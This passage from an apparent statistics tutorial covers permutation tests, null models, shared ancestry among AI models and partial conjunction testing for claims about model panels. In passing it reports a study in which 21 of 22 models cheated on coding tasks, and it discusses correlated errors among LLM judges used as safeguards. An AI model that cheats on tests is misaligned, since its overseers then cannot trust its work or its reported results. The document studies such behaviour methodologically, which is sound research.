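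To test a claim that a behaviour is widespread, the analyst has to let the behaviours' totals vary, for instance by shuffling flags within each model. With 200 behaviours, if model i has r_i flags, it has a flag for any given behaviour after the shuffle with probability r_i/200, independently of the other models. The number of flags for one behaviour therefore follows the Poisson-binomial distribution, with r_i/200 in place of the noise rate.

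Shuffling avoids having to estimate noise rates, but the r_i flags include the correct ones. Suppose all 12 models in the earlier example have the same 20 of the 200 behaviours, and the test never misses them. A model with a 5% noise rate will then have about 20 + 9 = 29 flags, so the shuffle gives it a flag rate of 14.5%. Across the panel, about 10 behaviours would be expected to have five or more flags under the shuffle, compared with 0.5 from the noise rates alone. The 20 real behaviours have 12 flags each and would still stand out easily, but a behaviour that only five or six models share might not.

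Shuffling within models also assumes that all behaviours are equally prone to false flags. If the grader misunderstands a few of them, as in the earlier example, those few will look widespread compared with the shuffled tables. Shuffling only among behaviours of a similar type, or with similar false-flag rates on control prompts, reduces this problem.

Restricting a shuffle in this way can change the conclusion. Parikh tested whether newer models give more conventional one-word answers, using 58 models from six providers. When Parikh shuffled release order within each provider, the trend was significant (correlation −0.27 between release order and how unusual the answers were, p = 0.042). But newer releases can include a different mix of small models and flagships than older ones. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation weakened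 to −0.12 and was no longer significant (p = 0.42).

### Species on islands

The shuffle that keeps both row and column totals became well known through a dispute in ecology, where the rows are species and the columns are islands. In 1975 Jared Diamond argued that competition between bird species had shaped which of them lived together in the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea. Some pairs of species never occurred on the same island, a pattern he called a checkerboard. Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied in 1979 with a null model in which species colonise islands at random, but the number of islands per species and the number of species per island stay fixed. They concluded that many of Diamond's patterns could arise without competition.

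The main objection was that competition may have helped determine the totals. If a strong competitor keeps other species off an island, the island has few species, and a shuffle that holds this number fixed preserves part of the effect it is supposed to remove.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that species A lives on islands 1 to 3 and species B on islands 4 to 6, so they share no island. If the shuffle keeps only the number of islands for each species, they share no island in one arrangement out of 20, and p = 0.05. If it also keeps one species on each island, they share no island in any arrangement, and p = 1. The same problem arises with complete agreement. In a panel of two models, every shared behaviour has a total of two, so a test that keeps the behaviours' totals can never detect that the models agree. With more models the test can detect some patterns, but it still discards whatever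 part of the effect is in the totals.

Even so, this null model is not impossible to reject. Gotelli and McCabe (2002), in *Species Co-occurrence*, applied it to 96 published tables of plants and animals. One of their statistics, the C score, is the average over all pairs of species of

(R_i − S) × (R_j − S)

where R_i and R_j are the numbers of sites that each species occupies and S is the number they share. It is high when species avoid each other. For each table, Gotelli and McCabe made 1,000 swaps to scramble it and then kept the tables from the next 1,000 swaps. The real C scores were on average 2.63 standard deviations above the shuffled ones, so species shared sites less than the null model predicts.

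The direction of the result agreed with Diamond's theory, but Gotelli and McCabe did not take this as proof of competition. Two species may avoid each other because they need different habitats, or because they evolved in different places and never spread. Similarly, if two AI models show the behaviour together more often than their totals predict, they may have a common ancestor, or they may both react to the same kind of prompt.

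Averaging over all pairs can also hide a strong effect in a few of them, because most pairs of species in a table may have no reason to compete. Gotelli and McCabe accept that this could make their tests too cautious. *Pairwise co-existence of Bismarck and Solomon landbird species* instead compares the number of islands each pair shares with a null distribution for that pair. For the 150 Bismarck species alone, this means 11,175 comparisons.

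The dispute lasted so long partly because much of Diamond's evidence was unavailable. According to Collins et al. (2011), the Bismarck data they analysed were not published until 2001, so earlier critics had to test his rules on other islands. Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2013), in *The checkered history of checkerboard distributions*, were still re-examining whether geographical distributions alone can reveal competition.

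### Three null models for 5,460 pairs

Parikh's One-Word Census raises the same problem of what to hold fixed. Its 105 models form 5,460 pairs, and Parikh looked for pairs that give the same unusual answers more often than expected. Three null models gave very different results, each after a correction for the number of pairs:

| What the null model takes into account | Pairs flagged | What can still make two unrelated models look linked |
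|---|---|---|
| How much a model would share with a random partner | 259 | Both often avoid the most common answer |
| How often each model avoids the most common answer | 515 | Both tend to pick answers of similar popularity when they avoid it |
| Both how often it avoids that answer and how popular its alternatives are | 0 | Not applicable |

The random-partner null model is too simple because most models give the most common answer most of the time. Two models that often give other answers will match each other on those answers more often than they match a typical partner, even if they have nothing else in common, because the other answers are also concentrated. When models asked for a condiment don't answer "ketchup", 91% of their answers are "mustard", so two independent models that both give an answer other than "ketchup" would both answer "mustard" about 0.91² = 83% of the time.

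When Parikh took this avoidance into account, the number of flagged pairs rose from 259 to 515. It could rise because Parikh used a separate test with its own null model rather than filtering the original 259 pairs. The strongest results were now mostly pairs from the same model family, such as Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, which makes them more plausible.

However, models also differ in how far they stray from the common answers. Of the different answers that Claude Opus 4.5 gave when it avoided the favourite, 82% were the second or third most popular in the panel, compared with 18% for Phi-4. Two models that both stick to the second and third choices will often give the same answer, even if they share no preference for particular words. Once Parikh's null model also included this tendency, no pair stood out.

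The absence of pairs that survive the correction does not show that all 5,460 pairs are unrelated. If only one pair were truly linked, its p-value would have to be below about 0.05/5,460, or 0.000009, to survive. Suppose two models would share an average of two rare answers by chance, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. The pair would need to share at least 11 to reach that level. A pair that shared rare answers at twice the chance rate would do so only about 0.3% of the time. Parikh attributes the result to the limits of the test, since a single pair shares too few rare answers across 96 categories.

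### Pooling pairs by family

More evidence becomes available when pairs are combined, so Parikh also tested whether models from the same family share more rare answers than models from different families. For each pair, the score s(A, B) adds up how often the two models gave the same answer when it was not the most common one. An answer with a share q of the panel's responses counts −log₂ q, so a match on an answer with a 1% share counts 6.6 and one with a 25% share counts only 2. The test statistic is

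D = average s within families − average s between families

The null model sorts the answers in each category into three groups: the most common, the second and third most common, and the rest. It keeps each answer's group but redraws the word from within that group. This preserves how often a model avoids the most common answer and roughly how uncommon its other answers are, but removes any preference for particular words.

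The real D was 6.01, while the null model gave an average of 2.66 with a standard deviation of 0.04. None of the 1,000 redrawn tables came close to 6.01, so the formula with the added ones gives p = 1/1,001. Relatives therefore do share particular rare answers, even though the test could not identify a single pair that does. The null average is about 44% of the real D, so about 44% of the raw difference between families comes from general habits that relatives share.

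The closest match was a relative for 56 of the 93 models that have a relative in the panel, compared with 43.0 under the null model (standard deviation 2.2), an excess of about 13 models. Comparing the 56 with zero, or with random matching, would have greatly exaggerated the excess.

The standard deviation of 0.04 measures only the variation from redrawing words for these models and categories, so it doesn't capture all the uncertainty in D. It also depends on how the redrawing treats repeated answers. Claude Fable 5, for example, named gouda as a cheese in all eight of its runs. If the null model redraws those answers separately, it treats one stable preference as eight independent choices, which makes the null distribution too narrow. The gap is wide enough that the family result would probably hold under a wider distribution, but this problem can change the outcome of a closer test.

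### How much to shuffle together

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), for example, uses a game in which an AI agent can pay to discover a danger facing another agent and then post a warning. One experiment tested whether showing who wrote the warnings matters. Thirteen open-weight models played the game with named and with anonymous warnings, in three replicates of 15 matched pairs of episodes each. Malenfant recorded six measures, including how often the agents paid for information and how often the team succeeded.

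If names make no difference, the labels "named" and "anonymous" are interchangeable. Swapping them reverses the sign of the difference between the two conditions, so the permutation test flips signs instead of moving entries around. The statistic is the sum of the squared average differences over all 13 models and six measures:

T = Σ_m Σ_j d_mj²

where d_mj is the change in measure j for model m, averaged over its three replicates. Squaring prevents an increase in one model from cancelling a decrease in another.

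Malenfant first flipped the sign of each model's result in each replicate separately, keeping its six measures together. With 13 models and three replicates, there are 39 blocks and 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, ways to assign the signs. A random sample of 500,000 of these gave p < 0.0001.

This test assumes the blocks are independent, but an unusual set of episodes could push all the models in a replicate the same way. To allow for that, Malenfant repeated the test, flipping the signs of all 13 models in a replicate together. With one sign for each of the three replicates, there are only 2³ = 8 assignments, and the p-value rose to 0.25.

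But 0.25 is the lowest p-value this version of the test could produce. Reversing all three signs leaves every squared difference unchanged, so at least two of the eight assignments always give the same statistic as the real data. A one-sided statistic, such as the average fall in team success, avoids this tie, but its p-value still cannot go below 1/8, or 0.125. The result is therefore not evidence that names make no difference, because three replicates are too few to show a difference if the models' results are correlated.

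More models would not help. If all the models flip together, only the number of replicates, R, matters:

| Replicates | Possible assignments | Lowest one-sided p | Lowest p for a squared statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

A study that allows for this dependence needs at least five replicates to reach p < 0.05 with a one-sided test, or six with a squared statistic.

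Even when signs are flipped separately for each model, the number of blocks can overstate the evidence. Ten of the 13 models never achieved team success in either condition, so flipping their signs doesn't change that measure, and only nine of the 39 blocks affect it. The largest single change was a fall of 22.2 percentage points in the team success of OLMo3.1-32B. When Malenfant used the largest change as the statistic, p was 0.2487 despite the 550 billion possible assignments. This model's three replicates all changed in the same direction, and random flips give them matching signs in two cases out of eight. A change this large therefore appears about a quarter of the time, regardless of the other models' signs.

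The right block to flip depends on what could make results vary together, which cannot be determined from the p-value. Shared episodes are a reason to flip all the models in a replicate together, while shared ancestry is a reason to flip all the models in a family together. In the 12-model example, the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 1/4,096 if every model is flipped separately. If the three models in each family are always flipped together, only four signs can vary independently, and the lowest possible value rises to 1/16.

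## Models with common ancestry or training data

Treating a family of three models as one unit makes sense only if its members tend to behave alike for reasons unrelated to the claim. They often do, because developers seldom build a model entirely from scratch.

The most closely related models share weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A developer can fine-tune an existing model (train it further on new data) or prune it (remove parts to make it smaller). Meta's Llama 3.2-3B, for example, is a pruned version of Llama 3.1-8B. A quirk of the original model may persist in every model derived from it.

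In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's outputs. This can pass habits between models that share no weights, even across companies. Parikh notes that DeepSeek distilled the outputs of a reasoning model into its chat model v3-0324. Some versions of Moonshot's Kimi sometimes introduce themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model, perhaps because they learned from text that Claude wrote. Inherited traits can last a long time. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows traits through lineages of up to ten generations. Three lineages passed the trait on, and at least one lost it.

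Models may also be alike because they learned from the same text, such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, or because their developers use similar post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Parikh studied post-training in OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with a published checkpoint after each step. Before post-training, 23% of the model's one-word answers matched the most common answer in the 105-model panel. The share rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, and barely changed in later steps.

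Part of that jump comes from the model learning to answer questions at all. But the untuned model already tended to give the panel's favourites the highest probability. Parikh compared the probabilities it gave to about six popular answers per category, and the panel's favourite ranked first in 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. The tendency therefore seems to come from the original training text, and fine-tuning makes it show up in the model's answers.

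Post-training can also introduce a quirk. When Parikh asked the untuned model about 200 times to pick a word, it never chose "serendipity", but after fine-tuning it chose that word 14% of the time. In one part of the fine-tuning data, a simulated random-word tool returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. This only suggests a link, since the word is rare in the data as a whole. But if several developers used similar data, their models could pick up the same quirk without a common ancestor.

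### Galton's problem

Anthropologists met the same difficulty in 1888, when Edward Tylor compared customs of marriage and descent in 350 cultures and argued that societies tend to develop in a common sequence. Francis Galton objected that some of the cultures had inherited their customs from a common ancestor or borrowed them from neighbours. A custom that arose once and spread to 20 cultures does not provide 20 separate pieces of evidence about why customs arise.

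Roberts and Winters explain in *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents* (2013) that ignoring Galton's problem exaggerates the number of independent cases, so unrelated traits appear linked. One of their examples is a correlation between acacia trees and languages that use tone to distinguish words. Jäger recounts this example in *Computational Typology* (2026).

Joseph Felsenstein made the corresponding argument for species in 1985. Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) illustrates it with two ancestors that each have 100 identical daughter species. Measuring all 200 species gives only two independent measurements. Felsenstein's solution, independent contrasts, uses the family tree to replace the species' values with differences between neighbouring branches. In this example, every difference within a group is zero, so only the difference between the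 two groups is informative.

Fine-tuning AI models from a common base resembles cultural descent, while distillation and shared web text resemble borrowing between cultures. Correcting for one source of similarity may not correct for the other. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated pairs of national traits with no causal link between them. When both traits depended strongly on shared cultural ancestry, ordinary regression found a false link in up to 36% of datasets, instead of the intended 5%. When both depended strongly on geography, the rate reached 77%, and it stayed above 50% after controlling for language family. Similarly, controlling for a model's developer would not remove similarity that comes from web pages used by every developer.

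The problem also affects published results. When Claessens and colleagues reanalysed 12 correlations between nations, accounting for both geographical and linguistic closeness, half became compatible with no association.

### The effective number of models

Suppose n models each give a result with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' results is r. The variance of their sum contains n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

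Var(average) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent models would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of models:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This equals n when r = 0, and it equals 1 when r = 1. It approaches 1/r as the panel grows, so at an average correlation of 0.1, even a thousand models carry less information than ten independent ones.

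In the 12-model example, relatives might receive the same false flags because they write alike, so a grader that misreads one also misreads the others. At the extreme, the test flags all three models in a family or none of them. Each model is then perfectly correlated with two of the other 11, so r = 2/11 and n_eff = 12/(1 + 2) = 4. Six or more flags now require only two flagged families. If each family is flagged at the average rate of 9.2%, the probability is

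1 − 0.908^4 − 4 × 0.092 × 0.908^3 = 0.045

If the errors were independent, it would be 0.0002.

| Correlation within families | Effective number of models | Probability of six or more flags | Expected number among 200 behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.0002 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.014 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.045 | 9 |

The middle row assumes that each family's three results are identical half of the time and independent otherwise. Even this moderate dependence makes a false finding about 50 times as common, so requiring six flags protects an analyst much less than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest.

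### Nine judges that count as two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine LLMs from seven families. Each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer was wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The models' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so

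n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine models were wrong on 51 items and all nine were right on 290. Multiplying their individual error and accuracy rates, which assumes that their errors are independent, predicts 0.04 and 29 items respectively.

The effective number describes the variance of an average and does not give the probability of a unanimous error. Two independent judges with the panel's mean error rate would both be wrong on about 11% of items, roughly twice the observed 5.1%. "About two votes" summarises how much information the panel holds, and an analyst shouldn't use it in other formulas as though the panel contained two judges.

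Hard items explain some of the correlation between the models' errors. To estimate how much, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation in the shuffled data was 0.060, which would make the nine models equivalent to 6.1 independent ones. Human disagreement therefore accounts for only a small part of the dependence, although Kohli sorted the items into just three levels of disagreement, and people and models may find different items hard.

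Some of the 51 unanimous errors are debatable. Thirty-six came from the third of the items that divided people most, and on average 35% of people chose the panel's answer. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity isn't the whole explanation.

Kohli also simulated a panel of ten people by drawing answers from the 100 that people had given to each item. This panel was equivalent to 5.8 independent people, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 between members. Drawing answers separately for each item removes any bias that particular people share across items, so real panels might be equivalent to fewer.

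Models from the same company were only slightly more alike than models from different companies. The correlation was 0.44 for both OpenAI's pair and Meta's pair, and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three highest correlations were all between models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. With only two same-company pairs, this is weak evidence about model families in general. Kim and colleagues found that errors were more similar when models shared a developer, and in Parikh's pooled test, related models shared rare answers. Still, Kohli's result makes it risky to treat two models as independent just because different companies made them.

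Adding more judges as correlated as the original nine would barely help, because the effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.56. Adding a single judge whose errors were uncorrelated with the others' would raise the effective number to 2.62, slightly above that limit.

Changes to the prompt made little difference. Rewording it or reversing the order of the labels left the effective number close to 2.2, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. The figure was 2.0 to 2.5 on three other datasets. All of these tests used the same nine models, so they show that the result is stable for this panel, but not that it holds for other panels.

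The same caution applies to models that check a study's labels. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* used seven models for this, all from outside the family under study, so that no model judged its own relatives. However, the seven came from two providers. If each provider's models made identical errors, the seven would provide about as much information as two.

### Correlation that belongs to the finding

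The r in the formula has to describe how alike the models would be if the claim were false. Estimating r from all of the observed data can remove the effect under study.

Suppose again that all 12 models really have the same 20 of the 200 behaviours and the test never misses them. If every model has a noise rate of 5% and the errors are independent, the test flags each model for 14.5% of the behaviours, and flags any given pair together for 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05² = 10.2% of them. The correlation between two models' flags is then

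r = (0.10225 − 0.145²) / (0.145 × 0.855) = 0.66

With this r, the 12 models appear to count as only 1.5 independent models. Yet the analyst has 12 independent detections of each of the 20 shared behaviours. The r is high because the models share the behaviours, which is what the analyst set out to show.

Flags on control prompts provide a better estimate of how correlated two models' errors are. With 200 controls and a false-flag rate of 5% for each model, the two should share 0.5 false flags on average if their errors are independent and ten if their errors are identical. Controls can therefore reveal near-copies, but estimating a small correlation would take many more.

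Controls are not enough to show that a behaviour arose separately in each model. Under the null model for that claim, the behaviour arose once and related models inherited it, so every flag may be correct even if the claim is false. The relevant r describes how often related models share behaviours of this kind, and an analyst can estimate it from behaviours other than the one under test. In Kohli's study, by contrast, the observed correlation of the errors is the right quantity, because the study measures how much information the panel's votes contain.

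### Measuring kinship

Developers often disclose little about a model's origins, so researchers have tried to infer them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares two models' weights. A neural network's hidden units can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing what the network does, and standard training methods are equally likely to produce any order. Unit 17 in one model should therefore have no special resemblance to unit 17 in another if the two began from separate random weights, but the units usually still correspond if one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

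This permutation test gives exact p-values by comparing the similarity of two models with their similarity after random reordering. Zhu and colleagues applied it to the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had further training equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, came from Llama 2.

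Someone could defeat this test by reordering a copied model's units. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed another test that first matches the units of the two models. It works across architectures and can identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B went into Llama 3.2-3B, but its p-values are no longer exact.

Both tests need access to the weights, which rules out most commercial models. They also treat two models as independent if their training started from separate random weights, even if one was distilled from the other or both were trained on identical data. A high p-value therefore doesn't show that two models' errors are independent.

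Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, infer kinship from outputs instead, using a method from genetics. They treat a prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. If P_1(a|g) is the probability that the first model continues prompt g with a, the similarity of two models is

S = Σ P_1(a|g) P_2(a|g) / √(Σ P_1(a|g)² × Σ P_2(a|g)²)

The sums run over all prompts and continuations. Suppose that on a single prompt, one model writes "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20% of the time, while another writes each word half the time. Then S = 0.50/√(0.68 × 0.50) = 0.86, and the distance between the models is −ln S, or 0.15. A standard algorithm then builds a tree from the distances between all pairs of models.

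Yax and colleagues used this method to build a tree of 111 open and 45 closed models. The tree grouped most models by family, and on mathematical prompts the method exactly reconstructed the known relationships among five descendants of Mistral 7B. It mixed together OPT, Pythia and Falcon, which come from different organisations. The training data for OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models included versions of Common Crawl, so the method probably detects some shared data that tests comparing weights would miss.

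A family tree is an imperfect description of how AI models are related. Biological trees put living species at the tips and extinct ancestors at the branching points, but Mistral 7B is still in use alongside its descendants. A model distilled from another family may have two parents, but a tree gives it only one. Commercial chat services add hidden text to prompts, which makes their models harder to compare with open ones.

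Inferring kinship from outputs can also be circular. If an analyst judges two models to be closely related because they give the same answers, and then discounts their agreement because they are related, the correction may erase a real finding. Measuring kinship on prompts unrelated to the claim reduces this risk. PhyloLM's distances are informative about tasks other than the ones they were measured on. Yax and colleagues used distances measured on mathematics or code prompts to predict the benchmark scores of model families left out of the fitting, and the average correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.68.

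### Ways to correct for kinship

The simplest correction is to keep one model from each family. Anthropologists similarly assembled a standard sample of 186 cultures that avoids close relatives. This approach discards data, and the choice of representative can affect the result. When Kohli kept the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of independent judges fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Seven judges from the panel have an average effective number of 2.09, so the smaller panel size explains only part of the drop. Kohli suggests that the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items.

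Choosing one model per family at random, many times over, avoids depending on a single selection. Parikh did this to check a ranking of the 105 models by how unusual their one-word answers were compared with the rest of the panel's. In all 200 random selections, the same three models were the most unusual and Claude Opus 4.5 was the least.

The Census also includes a leave-one-family-out check, which compares each model only with models outside its family. Otherwise, a model with many relatives might seem conventional because its relatives give the same answers. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.993 with the original. The largest effects were in OpenAI's GPT family, which has 16 models in the panel. GPT-5.6 Sol moved from 25th to 17th most unusual.

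This is strong evidence that family size does not drive the ranking. It does little to explain why the models agree, because models from different families can share training data. If all 105 models had learned to answer "oak" from the same web pages, leaving out a family would change almost nothing.

An analyst can estimate a margin of error by resampling whole families of models, just as one would resample questions. The spread of the results shows how much the conclusion depends on which families happened to be in the panel.

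Resampling works badly with few families. *GYROval* (2026) cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups and warns that with 11 to 20 models, tests at the 5% level produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Those rates are for panels where each model is its own group, and a panel has fewer families than models. With the four families in the 12-model example, the resampled standard error is about 13% too small on average. If the family averages are normally distributed, a test using this standard error and the usual cut-off of 1.96 would produce false positives about 19% of the time.

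A regression with family random effects keeps every AI model in the analysis and estimates how much of the variation lies between families. It treats each model's result as the sum of a component shared by its family and a component specific to that model. This is useful when the claim links two traits, for example that larger models cheat more. That link could arise simply because one developer makes large models that cheat and another makes small models that don't.

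Jäger uses languages to show how much common ancestry matters. One analysis tests whether languages that put grammatical markers before a word also tend to use prepositions, which come before nouns. Another tests whether languages with more speakers have a larger number of distinct sounds.

| Correlation | Ignoring families | Between families | Within families | Along the branches of a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
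| Prefixes and prepositions | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.50 (−0.67 to 0.98) | 0.35 (0.07 to 0.62) |
| Speakers and sounds | 0.39 | 0.58 | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |

Across 1,182 languages, the link between a language's number of speakers and its number of sounds looked very well supported until the analysis separated language families. The link vanished within families, so Jäger attributes it to geography and historical accident. The link between prefixes and prepositions survived, but the family model alone could not establish whether it also held within families.

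The last column comes from a model that uses a complete tree. Family random effects treat Spanish as equally close to Portuguese and Greek, whereas a tree can place it closer to Portuguese. *Bayesian models for comparative analysis integrating phylogenetic uncertainty* describes the usual approach, which converts the tree into a table of expected covariances between species. If traits change by random steps over time, the covariance of two species is proportional to the length of the history they share before their branches separate. The regression then gives less weight to agreement between close relatives.

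The result can depend heavily on the assumed tree and the assumed model of how traits change. In *Drift and Genome Complexity Revisited*, an ordinary regression on a measure of population size explained 64% of the variation in genome size across 29 species. Regressions that assumed traits change by random steps along a tree explained at most 9%. Under another model of change, the figure was 4% when all branches had equal lengths, but 61% to 64% when the lengths came from fossils or genetic data. With the fossil or genetic lengths, the fitted model showed no dependence between relatives, so it gave almost the same answer as ordinary regression.

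The ancestry tree is usually less certain for AI models than for biological species, so tree-based regression is best suited to open models with documented ancestry. For a mixed panel of commercial models, picking one model at random from each family or repeating the analysis with one family left out at a time requires fewer assumptions. Neither method can remove the influence of data that all the families share.

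### When kinship is part of the risk

These corrections suit claims that a behaviour arises independently, for example that training models to write code generally leads them to cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, 21 of the 22 models cheated under the plain prompt. If these were independent draws from a wider population, the result would rule out, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 80% of models in that population cheat. But the models come from seven providers. Counting each provider once gives seven out of seven, which rules out only shares below 65%, and this still assumes that the providers' models are independent of one another.

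Shared ancestry or training data also makes agreement among models weaker evidence that their answer is correct. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) uses a panel made up mostly of LLMs to score political positions in the Middle East, and describes agreement among nine models as "nine correlated readings". To look for a bias inherited from English-language media, the study compared models built in the United States with models built in China and found only a small difference. This is some evidence against a specifically American bias, but it can't rule out a bias that all nine models share, which can only be tested with evidence from outside the models.

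Models trained on the same text can also share errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models about 3,000 combinations of a writing system and a feature it might have. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them. Independent models with equal error rates would each have to be wrong on about 49% of the items to produce that many shared errors. If the models' actual error rates are much lower, their errors clearly coincide more often than independence predicts, but the agreement could still come from one misleading body of text in their training data.

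If a claim is about the risk that deployed models will fail together, it would be a mistake to remove the effect of common ancestry or training data. A company that uses Kohli's nine judges as a safeguard needs to know that 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if the judges erred independently. The cause of the shared errors matters only for how the company might fix them.

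A risk estimate should weight models by how much people use them. If only one of four families has a dangerous flaw, but that family handles 70% of all requests, the flaw counts as one independent case out of four even though exposure to it is 70%. Parikh's panel has no usage weights, and Parikh expects that adding them would give mainstream assistants from the major companies more influence. Parikh argues that these assistants' answers are so alike that a person who consults three of them is drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution.

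## Testing how many models show the behaviour

A flaw in one of 12 models calls for a different response from a flaw in ten of them, but some common tests give much the same result in both cases. Suppose a laboratory tests 12 models and calculates a p-value for each, under the null hypothesis that the model lacks the behaviour. If it then combines the p-values, a single model can make the combined p-value extremely small.

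*Admissibility in partial conjunction testing* (Wang and Owen, 2016) compares two sets of five p-values. In one set, the smallest is 10^−200 and the others range from 0.4 to 0.7. In the other, all five lie between 10^−10 and 10^−6. Fisher's method, which is based on the product of the p-values, finds the first set more significant, even though four of its five results are not significant.

Fisher's method tests the global null, the hypothesis that no model in the panel has the behaviour. Rejecting it supports only the claim that at least one model has the behaviour, however small the p-value.

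### The dispute in brain imaging

Neuroscientists argued over this point in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. They often want to show that a brain region responds to each of several tasks, or in each of several people. In 1999 Karl Friston and colleagues based such claims on the largest of the n p-values, one for each task or person. If the region responds to none of the tasks and the tests are independent, the chance that all n p-values are at or below p is p^n. The largest p-value then counts as significant at the 5% level if it is below 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.22 for two tasks and 0.78 for 12.

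These thresholds are correct for the global null, because 12 random p-values will rarely all be below 0.78. But suppose a region responds strongly to one task and not at all to another. Its p-value for the first task will almost always be tiny, and its p-value for the second will be below 0.22 by chance 22% of the time. A researcher using this threshold will therefore wrongly conclude that the region responds to both tasks in 22% of such cases, instead of 5%. Similarly, if 11 of 12 AI models clearly have a behaviour and one does not, a researcher using the 0.78 threshold would wrongly conclude 78% of the time that all 12 have it.

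Thomas Nichols and colleagues raised this objection in 2005. They proposed requiring each of the n results to be significant on its own, so the largest p-value must be below 0.05. In a reply, Friston and two colleagues agreed that the older test supported only the claim that at least one effect is real, but they considered the new requirement very conservative. For example, if 12 models all have a behaviour and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, all 12 tests will succeed only 7% of the time. Friston and his colleagues therefore suggested testing an intermediate claim, that more than a chosen number of the effects are real.

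### At least u of the n models

Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller developed a general test for such claims in 2008. It addresses the partial conjunction null, the hypothesis that fewer than u of the n models have the behaviour. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, sets aside the u − 1 smallest, and tests whether the remaining ones could all come from models without the behaviour. In the simplest version, which uses the Bonferroni correction, the p-value for "at least u models" is

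p = (n − u + 1) × p_(u)

where p_(u) is the u-th smallest p-value.

Suppose the sixth smallest of 12 p-values is 0.004. If fewer than six models had the behaviour, at least seven would lack it. At most six models have a p-value above 0.004, so any seven of these would include at least one with a p-value of 0.004 or less. The probability of that is at most 7 × 0.004 = 0.028, so the analyst can reject "fewer than six" at the 5% level.

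The table applies the formula to an invented panel of 12. The three p-values it leaves out are 0.11, 0.3 and 0.6.

| u | u-th smallest p-value | Multiplier | p for "at least u models" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 12 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 11 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 9 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 8 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.004 | 7 | 0.028 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 6 | 0.054 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.10 |
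| 9 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.16 |

Nine of the 12 models are individually significant, but the test supports only the claim that at least six show the behaviour. The analyst doesn't have to choose u in advance. The last u before the first p-value above 0.05 in the table is a lower limit on how many models show the behaviour, and this limit is too high at most 5% of the time.

Another version applies Fisher's method to the p-values that remain:

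p = P( χ² with 2(n − u + 1) degrees of freedom ≥ −2 × Σ_(i = u to n) ln p_(i) )

The chi-squared distribution (χ²) describes how large this sum tends to be when the p-values are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. In the example, this version gives 0.015 for "at least eight" and 0.075 for "at least nine". It supports a count two models higher than the Bonferroni version does because it also uses the moderately low p-values further down the list.

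However, Fisher's version requires independent p-values, and those from related models are rarely independent. The Bonferroni version remains valid however closely the models are related, because the probability that at least one of seven events happens is never more than the sum of their seven probabilities. It still requires each p-value to be valid, and a p-value that ignores chance variation in a shared prompt sample may be far too small.

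The conclusion also covers only the 12 models tested. If six of them descend from one base model, the behaviour may have arisen only once.

The test measures how many models have the behaviour, not how strongly they show it. Wang and Owen illustrate this with two more sets of five p-values. In one, the three smallest are 10^−100 and the fourth smallest is 0.049. In the other, the four smallest are all 0.048. A test for "at least four" leaves out the three smallest p-values in each set, because even overwhelming results for three models are no evidence that a fourth has the behaviour. It therefore gives slightly stronger evidence for "at least four" in the second set.

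### From datasets to models

*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) applied the test to language processing. Researchers in that field often compare two algorithms on many datasets and count those on which one is significantly better. Dror and colleagues wanted to replace this count with a lower limit that has a known error rate. Their datasets correspond to the models in a panel.

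A simulation compared two algorithms on 100 datasets where they were equally good, and was repeated 1,000 times. A method made an error in a run if it reported a difference on even one dataset.

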